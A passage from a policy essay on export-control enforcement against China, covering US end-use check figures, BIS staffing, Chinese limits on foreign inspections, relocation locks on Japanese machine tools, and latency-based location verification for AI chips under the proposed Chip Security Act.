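| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 |
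| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 |

These ratios make coverage look worse than it is, because most exports are harmless. BIS objected to the May audit on these grounds, pointing out that farm goods don't need national security checks. Still, 174 is fewer than the number of machines SMIC alone had bought from Applied Materials.

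Of the 642 checks in the table, 23 never took place. Another 76 stayed open past their deadlines, half of them for more than a year. In 13 of these cases, analysts had not put companies with bad results on the watch list, so BIS might have reviewed later licence applications from those companies without extra scrutiny. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations but rejected their conclusion that its enforcement was inadequate, saying that checks are only one part of enforcement.

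Better management would not give American officials free access to Chinese factories. Under Chinese regulations in force since December 2024, a company that receives a foreign government's request for an export control visit must report it at once and may not agree without the commerce ministry's consent. Violators can be fined up to 500,000 yuan, or up to 3 million in serious cases, and in the worst cases have their business suspended, according to *China's Reporting Regime for Strategic-Mineral Export Control Violations* (Hamamoto, 2026), a column for a Japanese compliance software company. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) writes that since July 2026 China has also invited reports about companies that accept unauthorised checks related to strategic minerals.

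To press for access, the United States adopted a policy in October 2022 of moving a company from the Unverified List to the Entity List if its government's lack of cooperation prevents a check within 60 days. Pan reported in the South China Morning Post that Chinese companies began contacting American officials to arrange visits. The number of checks nearly quadrupled the next year, although the end of China's pandemic restrictions probably helped. The policy puts little pressure on SMIC or Huawei, which are already on the Entity List.

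An inspector who gains access to a site may still miss diversion. The inspector can use a serial number to confirm in a few minutes that an etcher is at its declared address, but establishing whether it processes 28 nm or 7 nm wafers requires production records and someone who can read them.

### How many people do the checking

BIS grew from 403 funded positions in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024, but more than half of the new positions went to an office that protects American communications and technology supply chains. Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247, while licensing went from 217 to 218, according to GAO. The licensing workload had roughly doubled since 2012, CSIS reports. GAO also found BIS had made no long-term staffing plan since 2016. More recently, the agency lost nearly 20 percent of its rulemaking and licensing staff in a year, according to unnamed insiders quoted in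 Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

BIS had only 11 export control officers in foreign regions as of 2025, and dozens of countries were not covered, according to a proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026). BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries that fiscal year, and these officers carried out about 88 percent of them. If there were 11 officers throughout the year, each did an average of nearly 150 checks, or about three a week.

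By July 2026 BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas. Kessler (2026), the head of the agency, told Congress in his testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget*, that enforcement resources were "spread too thin". He asked for 65 officials overseas and for the enforcement unit to grow from 299 positions to 669. The agency requested $450 million and 1,077 positions in total, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Even if Congress funds the full request, new officers posted to China will need the ministry's consent for each visit.

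The United States still spends far more than its allies. BIS received $222.4 million for the 2024 fiscal year, almost twice what Germany planned to give its export control office in 2025. Much less information is public about METI and the Dutch authorities, and the Japanese staff numbers from after the Toshiba Machine scandal are decades old. Hamamoto's company cites METI data attributing 52 percent of violations in the 2024 fiscal year to classification errors, where exporters misjudge whether an item is on the list. Officials can find such errors in paperwork at home, but the exporter's files won't show whether a machine is being misused in a Chinese factory.

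The Netherlands has less to check than Japan because ASML makes most of the important Dutch machines and knows where it installed them. Japan has to follow many more exporters and types of product.

### Japanese machine tools that lock when moved

Japanese machine tool makers can police some exports without sending inspectors, because they fit advanced models with a relocation detection device. When a sensor detects that the machine has been moved, the controller locks it. The owner then has to ask the maker to unlock it, which gives the maker a chance to check the new location and user. DMG Mori, one of the largest makers, tells customers that it may refuse to restart a relocated machine on security grounds.

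The device addresses a problem that a licence cannot. A precision machine tool lasts for decades, and it can make car parts for one owner and parts for missiles or uranium centrifuges for the next. Japan has little legal power over the machine once it is abroad, but the maker can in practice still block its use for as long as the lock works.

Press reports have nevertheless placed Japanese machine tools at organisations linked to China's nuclear weapons programme. These reports alone don't prove that the devices failed, because the machines could be older models without them. A buyer can also get around the device by having the machine delivered to a front company and doing the forbidden work there. An owner with enough skill might replace the controller, as Kongsberg's employees did for Toshiba Machine's customer in Leningrad.

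### Could chipmaking machines have the same lock?

Chipmaking machines are in some ways better suited to this method, because the owner of a relocated lithography machine usually needs the maker's engineers to get it running again. A lock that only the maker can release would make the maker's involvement a requirement. If the maker activated each tool only at the address on the licence, the lock would also stop a buyer from having a tool delivered to a warehouse and then using it in a different plant.

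The lock would be weaker on etching and deposition tools, which local engineers can move and maintain more easily. It would also miss diversion in which the tool stays at its licensed location. For example, SMIC could send wafers from its advanced line to an etcher in the building next door, or switch a machine from 28 nm to 7 nm production.

The maker could catch those cases only if it knew what the machine was doing. A machine's operating records might show a change of process, and a licence could require the maker to report one. But Chinese law already restricts the transfer of such data abroad, and Beijing might treat the reporting as an unauthorised foreign inspection. The reporting would also give customers another reason to buy Chinese tools. Makers would have a conflict of interest, because they could lose a customer by reporting honestly.

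A government could still ask for three modest measures: location locks on new machines, activation at the declared site, and a duty to report any move. Under their existing rules, Japan and the Netherlands could make these measures conditions of licences for listed machines, but not for unlisted machines, which are exported without a licence.

### Locating AI chips

An AI chip is small and doesn't need its maker to install it, but it can answer a message. Most proposals for checking a chip's location rely on timing the answer. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay:

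maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore queries a chip and receives its reply 4 milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 800 km there and back, so the chip is at most 400 km away. The nearest part of China is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but not speed it up, so a chip in Shenzhen can't appear to be in Singapore unless someone extracts its key and uses it to reply from there.

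The smuggler can, however, keep the chip offline. Officials would then know only that the chip was not responding, and a chip in an unopened box does not respond either. Location checks would therefore give officials a list of places to inspect, not proof of smuggling. A chip in Malaysia would also pass the check even if a Chinese company were renting it remotely.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location verification before advanced chips leave the United States. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to impose the requirement, according to the legislative tracking site Legis1, while an August text from the House Rules Committee (2025) allowed a year. The requirement need not involve new hardware. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have accepted timed messages, regular on-site audits, or certificates from American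 companies that keep control of the chips. This flexibility lowers the cost but would let some sellers keep relying on paperwork and pre-arranged visits.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)). By July, its supporters expected to attach it to the Senate's annual defence bill, alongside the MATCH Act and another chip bill, the AI Overwatch Act (Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026)). The defence bill had not become law by 9 December, and whether the location requirement does depends on the final text.

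Critics object to location checks on chips for reasons of security, privacy and cost. Any function that answers outside messages gives hackers something to attack, and buyers may suspect that it does more than report a location. In July 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about supposed back doors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that there were any. Suspicion alone could reduce sales, even though a chip can send a signed reply to a timing message without any function that lets outsiders read a customer's data or switch the chip off.

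The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, says that timed messages protect users' privacy without enabling government surveillance. The messages reveal less than satellite positioning would, since one reply only places a chip within a radius of hundreds of kilometres. Replies to several servers could narrow the area, so privacy depends on who runs the servers and how long they keep the results.

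The burden on companies and BIS is harder to judge. Dunlap, a former senior BIS agent, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that companies were not ready and that false alarms would waste their time and BIS's. He preferred to spend more on end-use checks, paperwork and tracing goods through the supply chain. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software to locate its chips, which weakens the objection that companies are not ready. False alarms are still a concern, but BIS has so few inspectors that even an imperfect way of choosing which data centres to visit would probably be worth having.

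### Can better checks replace broader rules?

CSIS recommends that the United States and its allies spend more on licensing and enforcement. Even BIS was using computer systems from 2006 and 2008, and its head told Congress in March 2024 that they were inadequate.

CSIS also wants penalties large enough to deter, and suggests that governments consider personal fines and prison sentences. In November 2024 BIS fined the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries $500,000 for shipments to a company on the Entity List, about 3 percent of the shipments' value. American penalties have since risen, from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Kessler. But higher penalties deter only sellers who expect to be caught, and they don't reach a Chinese factory that no longer needs its supplier.

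CSIS urges allies to widen their rules as well as enforce them, by adopting China-wide restrictions, limiting their citizens' work for advanced Chinese fabs and claiming jurisdiction over some goods made abroad. It expects governments to find that existing laws allow more than they now admit, because allied officials told CSIS that after Russia invaded Ukraine they used existing powers for measures they had thought would need new laws.

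It is right to want both checks after delivery and wider rules, because checks cannot enforce a rule that does not exist. Suppose a Japanese inspector got into an SMIC plant and found an unlisted deposition tool being used to make 7 nm chips. If the seller had found no connection to weapons, nobody would have broken Japanese law, and the inspector could only write a report. That report might persuade METI to list the tool or the buyer, so checks can help a government decide which rules to widen.

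Country-wide rules make checks easier because an inspector does not have to establish what a factory produces. Relying on the rule alone is risky, though, because hundreds of thousands of AI chips probably reached China despite such a rule.

Immersion lithography machines are the goods for which checks come closest to replacing a broader rule, because they are few, large and dependent on their maker. The Dutch government could approve one for a 28 nm factory on condition that ASML's engineers regularly confirm how it is used, and stop the servicing if they are turned away. This would allow some legitimate sales that a total ban would end, but it would work only if Beijing tolerated the checks and ASML reported the results honestly. The same arrangement would be impractical for thousands of etchers and deposition tools, and nearly useless for components, which are soon built into other machines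 and hard to trace.
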